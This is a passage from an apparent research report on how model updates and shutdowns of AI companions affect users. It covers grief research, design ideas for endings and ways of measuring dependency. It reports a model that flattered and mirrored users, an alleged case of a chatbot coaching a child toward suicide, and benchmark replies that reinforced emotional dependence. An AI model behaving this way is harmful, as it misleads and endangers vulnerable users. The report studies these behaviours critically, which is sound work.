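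In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that a companion had become cold but otherwise thought and acted as before. Coldness alone raised expected mourning sixfold, largely because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual.

The second experiment complicates that explanation. Better language skills raised ratings of identity discontinuity from 18 to 46 points but raised mourning by only about eight points. People can apparently think that a companion has changed a great deal without grieving much, as long as it treats them no worse. An upgrade that made the companion less exclusively theirs upset participants much more, even though they agreed that the companion was technically more capable. Participants were reacting to short written scenarios that drew attention to the change. People living through an actual update might notice the change less or care about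 it more.

### What the #Keep4o protesters missed

After the August switch, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. Some users felt their companion could not exist on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

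Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these private grievances into a collective protest. Of the posts that complained about losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", about half did. This doesn't establish that coercion caused the protest, because people who feel forced into something naturally talk about their rights. The posts also came from just 381 accounts, and more than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories. Complaints about choice were not associated with more language of grief, so a provider that offers other models might calm the anger about choice and still leave people grieving for the one they lost.

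Wu collected 61,846 posts from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship and 31% its manner or the quality of its responses. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history. This fits the idea that character matters more than memory. However, users had less reason to complain about losing their history because OpenAI had kept their conversations.

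Some users think their companion is still the same individual after an update, but that the company won't let him speak. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions and surveyed 43. Nearly all the interviewees saw the platform as a conduit for the companion, and participants described companions after the GPT-5 update as "censored" or "lobotomized". People who believe the companion is still there have a reason to keep trying to reach him, which people who think he is gone don't have. A few participants preferred the new version, including one who said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

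The researchers also analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The community's mood had been improving slightly before GPT-5's release. It dropped little immediately afterwards, but then began to decline slightly. Because this was a change in trend rather than a single bad week, the update may have had a lasting effect on the community. But OpenAI also introduced its message-switching system during this period, which could account for some of the decline.

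### Ways to preserve a character

The surest way to preserve a character is to keep running the same model. Software developers can often request a dated version of an OpenAI model that doesn't change. But Wu points out that the latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version used in ChatGPT. So even users who can build their own app can't recover exactly the companion they knew in 2025.

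A fixed version also preserves the model's faults, and the company has to pay for computing that serves fewer people each month. But the experiments suggest that being able to go back helps somewhat. The option reduced expected mourning after a cold update from 51 to 39, though that was still far more than people expected to feel if nothing had changed. Offering the option when nothing had changed doubled expected mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference, so a provider should offer it only alongside a real change.

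During an overlap period, users can talk to both versions before the old one shuts down. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations a "limited transition period" on some older models while they adapt their work. Someone with an AI companion also has to adapt. Dana could try the new version on recipes and keep her evening conversations with the old one for a few weeks. The overlap would also give her time to say goodbye. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) notes that users whose relationships end through model updates receive no closure.

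Paying subscribers effectively had a six-month overlap between August and February, yet #Keep4o posts peaked around the final retirement. This isn't a fair test of whether an overlap helps, because people can only use one to prepare if they know it will end, and Altman's assurance in October gave subscribers reason to think they could keep using GPT-4o.

Gradual change might upset users less than a sudden replacement. Companies already make frequent small adjustments, such as OpenAI's update to the response style of GPT-5.2 on 10 February 2026. But small steps make it hard for users to work out what has changed, and some will blame themselves or the companion. Small updates can also go wrong, as when OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. A company that removed a beloved trait in unannounced steps would be deceiving its users, even if they suffered less,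 so it should tell them what it ultimately intends to change.

Providers could detect accidental changes before release by comparing the new version's character with the old one's. De Freitas and colleagues recommend testing for continuity of identity. A provider could, for example, ask regular users for permission to run both versions with their persona instructions and memories. Each version would reply to the same greetings, jokes, bad news and goodbyes, and users would guess which replies came from their usual companion. If they were right about half the time, they couldn't tell the versions apart, but if they were right 90% of the time, the provider would know that users would notice the update and could ask them what gave it away.

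Testing whether a persona's character has changed differs from asking which reply users prefer, because people may like a new persona's answer and still notice that the persona is different. It also differs from scoring a single quality such as empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)*, a clinical comparison of GPT generations, examines complaints that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "soulless", and concludes that a change in empathy does not explain them. If that is right, users were reacting to something that empathy scores don't capture, such as humour, rhythm or a willingness to take their side. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and a test of character would complement this by showing what else had changed.

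The remaining option is to let users define the persona themselves and reapply it to each new model. ChatGPT now offers base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed go much further and use written descriptions of the companion and "anchor words" meant to bring back its personality. One keeps a statement her companion wrote about himself, "in case I need to remind him".

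Written personas take little effort to create and give users some independence from the provider. They work best for people who designed their companion from the start, but in Rainie and Husser's survey, most people had customised nothing. Some users avoid giving instructions because they want to discover who the companion is, so writing the character down could spoil what they value about it. A provider could offer to draft a description from past conversations, which users could edit or ignore, but the new model's portrayal of the character would still differ from the old one's.

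### When people love the trait that harms them

Replika's removal of erotic role play was an easier problem than it seemed. The regulator was largely concerned about minors, while many of the people who mourned the change were adult subscribers. Reliable age checks could in principle have protected minors without taking anything from those adults.

GPT-4o is a harder case because the people it helped are less easily separated from those it harmed. The newspaper To Vima attributes both its popularity and its dangers to how the model built emotional connections, often by mirroring and encouraging users. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. In one of the lawsuits over the model, a mother alleges that it coached her child towards suicide.

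Suppose a man named Leo believes that his colleagues are plotting against him. Every evening his AI companion tells him that he sees what others miss, and he loves it for being on his side. After an update, it says that feeling watched must be exhausting and asks what his colleagues actually did. A clinician would call this an improvement, but Leo would say that his companion used to be loyal. Loyalty is a moral trait, and people find the loss of moral traits the most disruptive to identity. An overlap period or a written persona can't solve this, because the update is meant to change the very behavior Leo misses.

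The provider should first work out how much of the character has to change. The companion can stop endorsing Leo's theory and keep its nickname for him, its jokes and its patience. A character test would show whether the update had removed more than necessary. In its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI acknowledged that users had complained about "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models. Some of what people missed about GPT-4o was probably harmless, and a more careful update might have kept it.

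Letting adults keep the old version, just as they are free to take other risks, is a reasonable policy for risks that users can see, such as spending too many hours with a companion. Altman's promise in October amounted to this policy. But the policy works badly for Leo, because the belief that puts him in danger also makes the old version look like the only one he can trust.

Sending only sensitive messages to a safer model protects people without taking the companion away altogether. But it changes the companion's character when users are most vulnerable. Turley said that ChatGPT would reveal which model was active when asked, though someone in distress is unlikely to ask. A visible note from the company, separate from the companion's reply, would at least keep users from taking the change as a personal rejection, as many Replika users did.

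Removing a model can also do harm. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI companion named Jayce, warned that the loss of GPT-4o could lead to suicides. This was only her opinion, but Do and colleagues found that expressions of suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose when disruptions to AI companions began. Nobody knows how many people the removal of GPT-4o harmed, or how many the model would have harmed if it had stayed available.

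The more dangerous a trait is, the faster the provider should act. If a trait encourages suicide or feeds delusions, the provider should immediately remove it for everyone, explain the change in its own name and direct people to human help. Letting users return to the old version would ease their grief, but it would also restore the danger. If the trait mainly makes people too dependent, there is time to let users change their habits before the companion changes, and to run the old and new versions side by side until an announced date.

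*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion, Lucian. She says he has helped her recover from an abusive relationship. She is now working with a human therapist to cut her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. A sudden change in Lucian's character could disrupt that effort, but a few months' warning would let her and her therapist plan for it.

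## Grief after a companion is lost, and how an ending can be designed

A few months' warning would help Abbey and her therapist prepare for losing Lucian, but it might not prevent her grief. Television viewers often learn months ahead that a favourite character is leaving, and some grieve anyway. Researchers began measuring viewers' reactions in the early 2000s, long before companion apps became popular.

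### When a television character leaves

A parasocial breakup is the end of a viewer's one-sided bond with a performer or character. It can happen when the show finishes, the character dies or the viewer stops watching. *Parasocial breakups* (Cohen, 2003) presents a questionnaire that measures how upset people expect to be. Women in Cohen's samples formed stronger bonds than men but did not expect to take a breakup harder. Teenagers expected to be more upset than adults.

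In *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (2004), Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite characters went off the air. The respondents expected to feel much as people do after a real relationship ends, and those with an anxious attachment style expected to feel worst.

Viewers who actually lost a character reported milder distress. *When good friends say goodbye* (Eyal and Cohen, 2006) surveyed students after the last episode of *Friends*. The strength of their bond with a favourite character was the best predictor of distress, and loneliness also predicted it. *Farewell on screen* (Möri, 2024) summarises this result as a reaction like the loss of a friend, but weaker. In Möri's own surveys of viewers of streaming series, average distress was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

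This gap is a reason to be cautious about the experiments that asked companion app users to imagine an update and predict how much they would mourn. It doesn't prove that viewers overestimate their future grief, because different people answered these surveys.

Warning and a good farewell don't guarantee closure either. Fans of the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* learned in March 2022 that it would end after 37 years, and they praised the finale that July as a fitting goodbye. Gerace (2024), in *When TV neighbours become good friends*, surveyed 1,289 fans shortly afterwards and found considerable grief and little sense of closure, but also great gratitude for the series. Most were devoted fans who had chosen to take part, and closure may have come later.

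There are reasons to expect the loss of a chatbot to hurt more than the end of a television show. Unlike a television character, a chatbot may have asked the user about her day. Viewers can also rewatch *Friends* after it ends, but users can't continue a conversation by rereading old chats.

### Three ideas from research on grief

Ambiguous loss is a loss without clear finality, in which the lost person or companion seems partly present and partly gone. The family researcher Pauline Boss developed the idea, which describes what relatives of a missing person or of someone with advanced dementia experience. It also fits Travis Butterworth, who could still open Replika and talk to Lily Rose after she had stopped behaving like herself. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental health chatbots, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) call a system in this state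 "zombie AI".

Boss's theory implies that uncertainty delays grieving, because people can't easily mourn someone who might come back. The television research gives this little support. Möri compared viewers who knew a series would return, viewers who didn't know, and viewers who knew it was over. Uncertainty was no more distressing than a temporary break, and in one comparison a definite ending was more distressing than a temporary one. Her second study found no clear pattern. However, not knowing whether *Bridgerton* will get another season is a very mild uncertainty compared with talking to a partner that has kept its name but now sounds like a stranger.

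Disenfranchised grief is grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate. A woman whose husband dies gets time off work and meals from the neighbours, but if her chatbot companion disappears, she may tell nobody because she expects people to laugh. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) adds that a shutdown affects every user at once, which has no parallel in ordinary bereavement. That could make the loss harder, but it also means that users can find thousands of people online that same week who understand it.

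In a study by Lee and colleagues, people with ChatGPT companions found OpenAI's changes more disruptive than the views of their friends or the public, so ridicule may not be the main source of pain.

The dual process model, by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, describes healthy grieving as movement back and forth between confronting the loss and attending to the life that continues without the lost figure. Someone who has lost an AI companion might reread old conversations and cry on Tuesday, then go to a pottery class on Wednesday in the hour she used to spend talking to it. Neither activity is the one right way to grieve, and she could get stuck in either. The model suits AI companions better than the five stages of grief, which assume steady progress towards acceptance of a loss that is clearly final.

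### The last days of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. A few days before they lost access, users realised that the app was in trouble, and Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing it online. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, she obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), 58 users answered her open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown.

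Most people described a complicated experience, both emotional and technological, and compared it to a death or regarded it as one. A man called Mike in the article said that losing his companion, Anne, felt like "losing the love of my life". Syracuse University reports that others were only disappointed.

These users knew that their companion was a program. Banks told Scientific American that they said something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Reminding them that the companion was only software would therefore have given them no new information.

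The few days' notice gave people time to say goodbye, and many planned for the closure with their companions. Most coped by saving the persona so they could recreate it on another platform. Many also turned to forums, where other users took the loss seriously. Banks warned that without such recognition, people "may be going through deep grief with no support".

Her participants were volunteers from an online community, so the sample probably overrepresented the most attached users. The study also ended soon after the app did, so it can't show how long the grief lasted or whether Mike kept talking to a copy of Anne.

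### Who tries to repair the loss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for such experiences on a much larger scale in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They studied discontinuation, meaning any event that ends or seriously disrupts a bond with an AI, whether the company, the user or outside circumstances cause it. In January 2026 they downloaded every available post from five Reddit communities about chatbots and AI relationships. Removing deleted and empty posts left 307,717, about 84% of them from the Character.AI community.

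Two of the researchers read 500 random posts and agreed that 50 concerned discontinuation. Searching for words such as "goodbye" missed posts that described a change of personality or used metaphors, so the team used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to check every post against their definition. In the sample of 500, it found 41 of the 50 posts and wrongly flagged 27 others. It flagged 86,551 posts across the whole collection.

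That last number is not a count of lost companions. The model flagged 14% of the sample but 28% of the collection, a gap too large to be chance. Many of the flagged posts in the sample were also irrelevant. The findings come from about 800 posts that the researchers analysed by hand, in repeated rounds, until new posts added nothing to their categories.

Many of these users saw the companion as separate from the company and its technology. One wrote of moving a companion to another service, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Others accused the company of tearing a companion apart or wiping its memories. A few didn't make this distinction. One user with a whole "AI family" on GPT-4o concluded that its members would keep their memories on GPT-5 but would not be the same beings.

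The separation affects what people do next. Users who believed that the company had trapped an intact companion behind new restrictions tried to rescue it by adjusting prompts, reloading old conversations and asking for ways round the safeguards. Some could not stop. One user kept feeding archived letters and memories into new chats, knowing that the companion would eventually "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who considered the loss final tended to look back on the relationship and move on.

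This is a plausible account of how people get stuck, but the study's method may overstate the link. The researchers often learned that someone thought a loss was reversible because the person was asking how to reverse it, while people reflecting on a past loss seldom said whether they thought it was final. The evidence for the belief was therefore partly the same as the evidence for the behaviour. Each post also captures only one moment, so someone asking for a fix in March may have accepted the loss by May.

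Users who refused to accept the loss of a companion were sometimes right to hope. Replika and OpenAI both brought earlier versions back, at least for a while.

Users who chose to end the relationship seemed to find more closure. They asked for less help and more often wrote as if the relationship was over. One person credited a companion with helping her realise she was transgender and gave it up to live fully offline. Another set rules with a non-romantic AI assistant, including no "one last message" and no replacement character, and also sought support from people.

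But chosen endings can hurt badly too. The study opens with a married man who uninstalled the app because it was taking over his thoughts, and wrote, "Now I feel empty." Chosen endings were uncommon in the posts, and people who can decide to leave may have been less dependent to begin with. A company can't assume that a "leave" button will bring the same peace to someone who doesn't want to go.

### How strong the evidence is

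*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment. Its database search found 977 distinct records, of which only 14 met its criteria. Seven were qualitative, three combined methods, two analysed large collections of text and two were one-time surveys. Some of the 14 concerned attachment or imagined loss rather than an actual disruption.

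The reviewers rated 13 of the 14 studies as high quality, but the rating reflects how well each study carried out its own design, so a well-run interview study can score highly without establishing cause. The reviewers conclude that the evidence shows associations between disruptions and distress. The reports of depression, anxiety and withdrawal came largely from what users wrote online, not from clinical diagnoses. Much of the research concerned Replika, and the search excluded papers behind a paywall.

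Lai notes that studies of losing an AI have mostly examined dedicated companion apps and discontinued social robots. Researchers know much less about what happens when a company removes one model from a general assistant but keeps the service running.

Little is known about how long the grief lasts. Smith and colleagues report that negative forum posts remained more common for close to a month after Replika removed erotic role play. That finding describes the forum as a whole, where posts can become less negative because the saddest members have left. Researchers would need to survey the same people before a planned closure and for at least a year afterwards, using established measures of grief and depression.

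Designers who want to soften an ending have good reason to believe that some people grieve deeply for a lost AI companion, but hardly any basis for saying how many do or how many become ill.

### Four principles and a cloud

Poonsiriwong and colleagues combined their findings from the posts with theories of grief and motivation into four design principles. They illustrated these with realistic screens for an imaginary app whose companion is a cloud. They chose a cloud because people already know that clouds form and disperse, so its appearance would prepare users for an ending from the start. It also looks less like a romantic partner than a human avatar does.

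| Principle | What the prototype does | The observation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Suggests ending the relationship once the user has made progress with other people; marks the ending with a shared ritual | Users who chose an ending seemed to find more closure |
| Restoration, not rumination | Invites the user to "explore a new story" and shows how she has used her social skills in real life | Users who thought a loss reversible kept trying to repair it |
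| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Labels role play, keeps an exit button visible and asks afterwards what the user learned | Users who described a companion as a person expressed more intense grief |
| Relatedness, not dependency | Suggests contacting an old friend and lets the user write the message there and then | Some users had turned to AI because human company felt out of reach |

The posts support the case for clear endings fairly well, since many users couldn't tell what had changed or whether it would last. The prototype goes beyond this evidence on one screen, where the cloud itself proposes ending the relationship to keep the user from relying on it too much. In the posts, users favoured endings they chose themselves. The ritual also describes the companion as meaningful but not real. Soulmate's users already knew this, and a mourner might take it as another dismissal of her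 grief.

The second principle addresses a pattern that the researchers observed, but its remedy comes from theory. The dual process model calls for time with the loss as well as time away from it. Most of the screens for this principle direct users to new skills and new stories, so they offer little help to someone who wants to spend an evening being sad about the cloud.

Labelling role play is easy and probably harmless, but the link between seeing a companion as a person and grieving for it doesn't show that a label would prevent either one. The link may exist because people who are already grieving use more personal language. If a label weakened the bond, it might also weaken the comfort. That would matter to someone who wants company at night, but hardly to someone rehearsing a difficult conversation with her boss.

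The fourth principle depends most on the researchers' own view that AI companions should lead people to human relationships. Some evidence suggests that people won't make that move unaided. During the television writers' strike of 2007–08, researchers questioned more than 400 college students who had lost their usual programmes. Scientific American's *Loss of TV Friends Can Cause Distress* reports that those who watched for companionship were the most upset, and that losing television did not push people into socialising. A prompt to message a friend might help when free time alone doesn't. It could also be cruel to someone who has no friend to message, and the MIT team acknowledges that the human relationships it hopes for may not be available to everyone.

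Nobody has yet tested the prototypes on users, as the researchers acknowledge. They offer the screens as material for discussion among designers. Some features would be easy to test. A company could randomly show departing users either the ordinary deletion page or one that reviews what they did with the companion's help, then ask both groups a month later how they were sleeping, whether they had reinstalled the app and who they had spent time with.

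### Should a companion come with an end date?

The most radical of these ideas is to tell users from the start how long the companion will last. No major platform had done this, so the Reddit posts can't show how people would respond.

Psychotherapy provides the best argument for designing an ending. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which clients who had agreed with their counsellor to stop felt prepared and found the ending natural, while those whose counsellor ended it felt disappointed and worried. Fixed-length therapies also have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones, perhaps because a known end encourages people to get on with the work. Kelly and colleagues recommend giving a lot of support at first, then gradually handing responsibility back to the user, with fewer or less frequent exchanges towards the end.

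But a companion, unlike therapy, may not have a purpose that can be achieved. An end date makes sense for an app that coaches someone through her first term at university. If designers make a housebound woman's chatbot shut down after a year because they believe in closure, they cause her a needless loss. Kelly and colleagues suggest that some continued access may be better than even the best-planned complete withdrawal. They also worry that announcing the end at the beginning could weaken the bond that makes a mental health tool work.

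A date fixed in advance can also fall at a terrible time. If Dana's companion had been due to end the week Sam left, no script would have made that ending healthy. She would need at least the right to postpone it, though a date that users can always postpone may not prepare them for the ending.

Knowing the end date doesn't remove the distress either. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up for four weeks, yet their separation distress rose mostly in the last week. The trial had no open-ended group, so it can't show whether knowing the date made the ending easier.

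How the story ends may also matter. Knox and colleagues point out that users who have bonded with a companion might strongly object to a programmed death. They recall that children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but that some later versions grew up, found a partner and left instead. A happy departure could relieve a user's guilt about abandoning a companion, but an adult who half believes the story might feel left for someone else.

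The evidence doesn't justify a compulsory lifespan for companions in general. Apps with a definite goal could reasonably offer a fixed lifespan if users choose it before they become attached and can change their minds. Providers of open-ended companions could instead make it easy to leave at any time and tell users at the outset that the service may change or close.

### Letting the persona say goodbye

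When a service closes, the company usually sends every user the same notice. A farewell from the persona could mention details from the user's life, such as a choir, an exam or a bad winter. Soulmate's users arranged something like this themselves, and Banks's finding that they often faced the closure together with their companions suggests that many wanted it. Unlike a dead link, a farewell would also mark the ending clearly.

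The danger is that users will think the persona chose to leave. Replika's users took the app's new restrictions as personal rejection partly because the companion delivered them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who attributed a change to the companion's own will rarely tried to reverse it. A company could exploit this by having the persona announce that it has decided to leave, and might get fewer complaints. But users would grieve over a decision the companion never made, and might spend months wondering what they had done wrong.

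A farewell can also become a plea if the persona says it is frightened of the dark or promises to wait for the user. This can make her feel she should rescue it when she has no way to do so. Generated text is hard to control in such a conversation, particularly if she asks whether being shut down will hurt.

The company should therefore announce the closure in its own name, with the reason and the date, and leave the persona to talk about the user. On the last evening, Dana's persona might write, "The company is closing this service tomorrow, so this is our last conversation. In spring you couldn't face ringing Amira, and you've had lunch with her four times since." The message makes no claim about the persona's feelings, and what it says about Dana will still be true after the service closes.

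This is harder for a companion that has told a user for two years that it loves her. If it suddenly turns matter-of-fact in its last week, she loses the character before the service ends. It would be kinder to let it keep its nicknames and jokes but stop it from expressing fear, blame or a wish to be saved. If she asks whether it will suffer, it should tell her that she doesn't need to look after it.

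The conversation should also be optional, and it shouldn't be the only help available. Kelly and colleagues recommend a longer handover and earlier referral to human services for people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts. Some users will want to say goodbye several times, and others will prefer to remember an ordinary chat.

### Rebuilding the companion elsewhere

Many users don't accept that their last conversation with a companion has to be final. The 14 studies in the review by Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe people who moved their backups to another platform or tried to get round new restrictions. Others deleted the app, set themselves time limits or reminded themselves that the companion was artificial. Some came to avoid chatbots altogether, and some gradually spent the time with other people instead.

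*After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) followed 114 accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo before and after the AI service Doubao closed its user-built characters in July 2026. Accounts that used more relational language before the closure, such as farewells and references to a shared history, later posted more about saving records and reconstructing the character. This held even after the researchers adjusted for how much each account had already posted about saving and reconstruction.

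After the shutdown, far more posts discussed preserving records (290 of 1,779) than reconstructing a persona (45), while 199 discussed moving one to another service. These counts include reposts and news, and discussing an action doesn't mean taking it, so they don't show how many people did any of these things. The 114 accounts were also unusually active. Still, the difference is a reminder that someone can want to keep a companion's words without wanting to recreate the companion.

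The simplest argument for rebuilding is that it's the user's companion and her decision. Rebuilding may also work. Rae moved Barry's memories to her own platform and felt that he was still with her, even if he wasn't quite the same. A loose comparison is with "griefbots", which imitate someone who has died. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* reports that the 16 participants in one study were "largely positive" about them. The study is tiny and concerns a different loss, but it gives no sign that talking to a copy must stop people from grieving.

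Recreating a companion on a new service can also do harm, as with the user who kept reloading the letters and watching the companion die again. A poor copy may prolong an ambiguous loss, because good replies suggest that the companion is still there and bad ones undo that impression. The new service can close too. And someone who was harmfully dependent on the original may transfer that dependency to the copy, when the closure might have been a chance to end it.

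Nobody has compared people who rebuild a lost companion with people who don't. Reddit posts probably make rebuilding look worse than it is, because people who succeed have little reason to ask for help there. People who gave up without asking for help are missing too.

For now, it makes sense to save the records and decide about rebuilding later. Kelly and colleagues suggest that an exported history can serve as a "transitional object", something to hold on to while the user adjusts, much as a child keeps a blanket. Dana could put the file away for a month. If she still wanted to try after that, she could give herself two weekends to get the new version right and ask a friend to check how it was going. A copy that comforts her and leaves her evenings free may be worth keeping. If she is still adjusting its instructions at 2 a.m. in the third week, and likes the replies less each time, the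 friend has good reason to suggest stopping.

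## How dependency is measured

Researchers and companies measure dependency by questioning users, testing how models respond to people who seem attached, and scanning live conversations for warning signs. A friend can notice when someone is tired and no longer enjoys their AI companion's replies, but researchers with thousands of participants and companies with hundreds of millions of users need measurements that work on people they don't know.

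### What questionnaires ask

Most research on dependence uses questionnaires in which people rate how strongly they agree with statements. One example is the AIDep-22, a scale for students with 22 statements on four topics. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and higher scores meant more dependence.

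| Topic | Sample statement | Who might agree without being harmfully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" | Someone facing a deadline |
| Functional dependence | "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI" | A student who has decided the tasks are pointless |
| Cognitive dependence | "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" | Anyone in a hurry |
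| Loss of control | Having tried to use AI less, but never succeeding for long | Few people, unless the use does them no harm |

Researchers who report only a total dependency score can't distinguish between different patterns of dependence. An accountant who relies on an assistant all day but can stop using it at six could score highly on everything except loss of control. A man who can't stop talking to an AI companion at night but does his own coursework might get the same total.

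*Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this report's definition of harmful dependency, which requires both loss of control and damage. The researchers interviewed Chinese college students, drew on theories of problematic internet use, and arrived at 20 statements about uncontrollable use, withdrawal symptoms, using the chatbot to change mood, and negative effects. They confirmed with a second sample of students that the statements fall into those four groups.

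Many other researchers adapt an older questionnaire by changing its subject. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses five statements adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, including "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence." *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes a scale for adolescents that started as a measure of craving for a partner. The choice of original matters because researchers will describe the same heavy users as addicted if they adapt a smartphone scale and as lovesick if they adapt a relationship scale.

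Adapted scales can also mix up attachment and dependence. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* uses five statements adapted from a scale about human relationships and another about robots. The statements cover perceived emotional connection as well as reliance, so a teenager who is doing well and feels close to a chatbot would score higher on "dependence" than one who feels nothing for it.

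Researchers usually support a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a number that is close to 1 when people answer the statements consistently. It was 0.93 for the AIDep-22 and 0.948 for the five statements given to adolescents. With only five statements, an alpha of 0.948 implies an average correlation between them of nearly 0.8, so each adds little to the others. A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures dependency, since five statements about enjoying chess would have a high alpha too.

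Few of these scales have a threshold above which a person counts as dependent. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses a scale of eight statements, each rated from 1 to 7, with no clinical cut-off. The scale can show that one student scores higher than another, but any claim that a certain percentage of students are dependent would require an arbitrary threshold.

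The studies also examine different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found six that focused on psychological and emotional dependence. One applied a theory of romantic love to ChatGPT, and another examined whether parents and friends who ignore teenagers for their phones make the teenagers more dependent on AI. Their scores can't be pooled as if they measured the same thing.

Researchers could better validate dependency questionnaires by comparing scores with evidence that doesn't come from questionnaires. They could have clinicians interview high and low scorers without knowing their scores, ask partners or flatmates what they have noticed, and test whether a high score predicts lost sleep or missed work months later. They would also need participants other than students, since many companion users are middle-aged or older.

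### Signs in behaviour

People who have never tried to use their companion less can honestly disagree with questionnaire statements about failed attempts to cut down, even if they would fail at it. Researchers could test this by asking participants to choose one evening a week without the companion and recording how many keep to it. Someone who manages this easily, even while disliking it a little, gives stronger evidence of control than questionnaire answers can.

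Asking about events gives clearer answers than asking about feelings. "How many times in the past month did you delete the app and reinstall it?" leaves less to interpretation than "I find it hard to control my use". A company could count reinstallations itself, but its count would include people who reinstalled the app because they had bought a new phone.

Displaced contact with people is harder to measure because researchers need to know what someone would have done without the chatbot. The survey of older adults in Guangzhou by Chen and colleagues used the Lubben Social Network Scale, which has six questions about contact with family and friends, chances to discuss private matters, and available help. If researchers ask these questions only once, they can't distinguish a person who dropped her friends for a chatbot from one who had no friends to begin with. They also need answers from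 before the person started using the chatbot, and a comparison group to show how much friendships change without one.

Behaviour can also show that people are attached to a chatbot without showing that the attachment harms them. For example, some people in the month-long trial chose to stay and say goodbye to their chatbot.

Companies can measure time spent much more easily than any of these signs, but time alone is a poor guide to dependency, as the Guangzhou survey illustrated. A company also sees only how people use its own product, so a user who starts spending her evenings on a rival app instead appears to have recovered. Time is more informative when compared with limits the user set herself.

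### What a model replies to a declaration of love

Testing a model is cheaper and quicker than following users, and a company can do it before anyone uses the model. The test measures whether the model behaves in ways that might encourage dependency. It can't measure dependency itself, because no real user is involved.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind, built at the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers selected 53 detailed accounts of companionship from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and identified the behaviours that users described, such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it while grieving or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote messages illustrating each behaviour. The researchers removed a few poor ones, leaving 368 messages that covered 31 behaviours in four categories: the traits users see in the assistant, their vulnerabilities,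 their relationship with it, and their emotional investment.

The model under test replies once to a single message, and an AI judge labels what the reply does. Agreeing too readily, claiming human feelings, prolonging the conversation and presenting the AI as better than people count as reinforcing companionship. Suggesting human support, admitting professional or technical limits, and resisting being treated as a person count as maintaining boundaries. A reply can do both, as the replies from all four models did when a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them.

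| Model | Encouraged the bond | Set a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Was glad the user felt supported | Mentioned professional counsellors |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Was glad the user felt understood | Encouraged human relationships, at some length |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Offered to listen at any time | Said the user deserved care from people around them |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | Said the user brightened its day | Noted that it doesn't experience things as humans do |

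Across the benchmark, every model showed reinforcing behaviours much more often than boundary-maintaining ones. Models from different companies also differed in which boundaries they set in response to the most sensitive messages. The models date from 2025, so the finding is more useful as evidence that such differences exist than as a guide to current products.

The labels don't always match what is good for the user. Asking a grieving man how the funeral went could count as prolonging the conversation, while a stock sentence about seeing friends counts as redirecting him to people even if he skips it. Kaffee and colleagues also didn't track any users, so the benchmark can't show that a model with more reinforcing replies makes people more dependent. The month-long trial suggests that people may not grow most attached to the most effusive model.

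### Why one reply is not enough

A bond usually forms over many replies that each look harmless. In the first week, Dana thanks the chatbot for remembering her exam, and it says it was glad to help. Two weeks later, she tells it that it understands her better than most people, and it thanks her for her trust. By the sixth week she has stopped ringing Amira, and the chatbot says it will always be there. If a test presents only her last message, as if from a stranger, the same model may answer carefully. In the full conversation, a careful answer would break with how the model has responded to her affection for six weeks, and the model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far.

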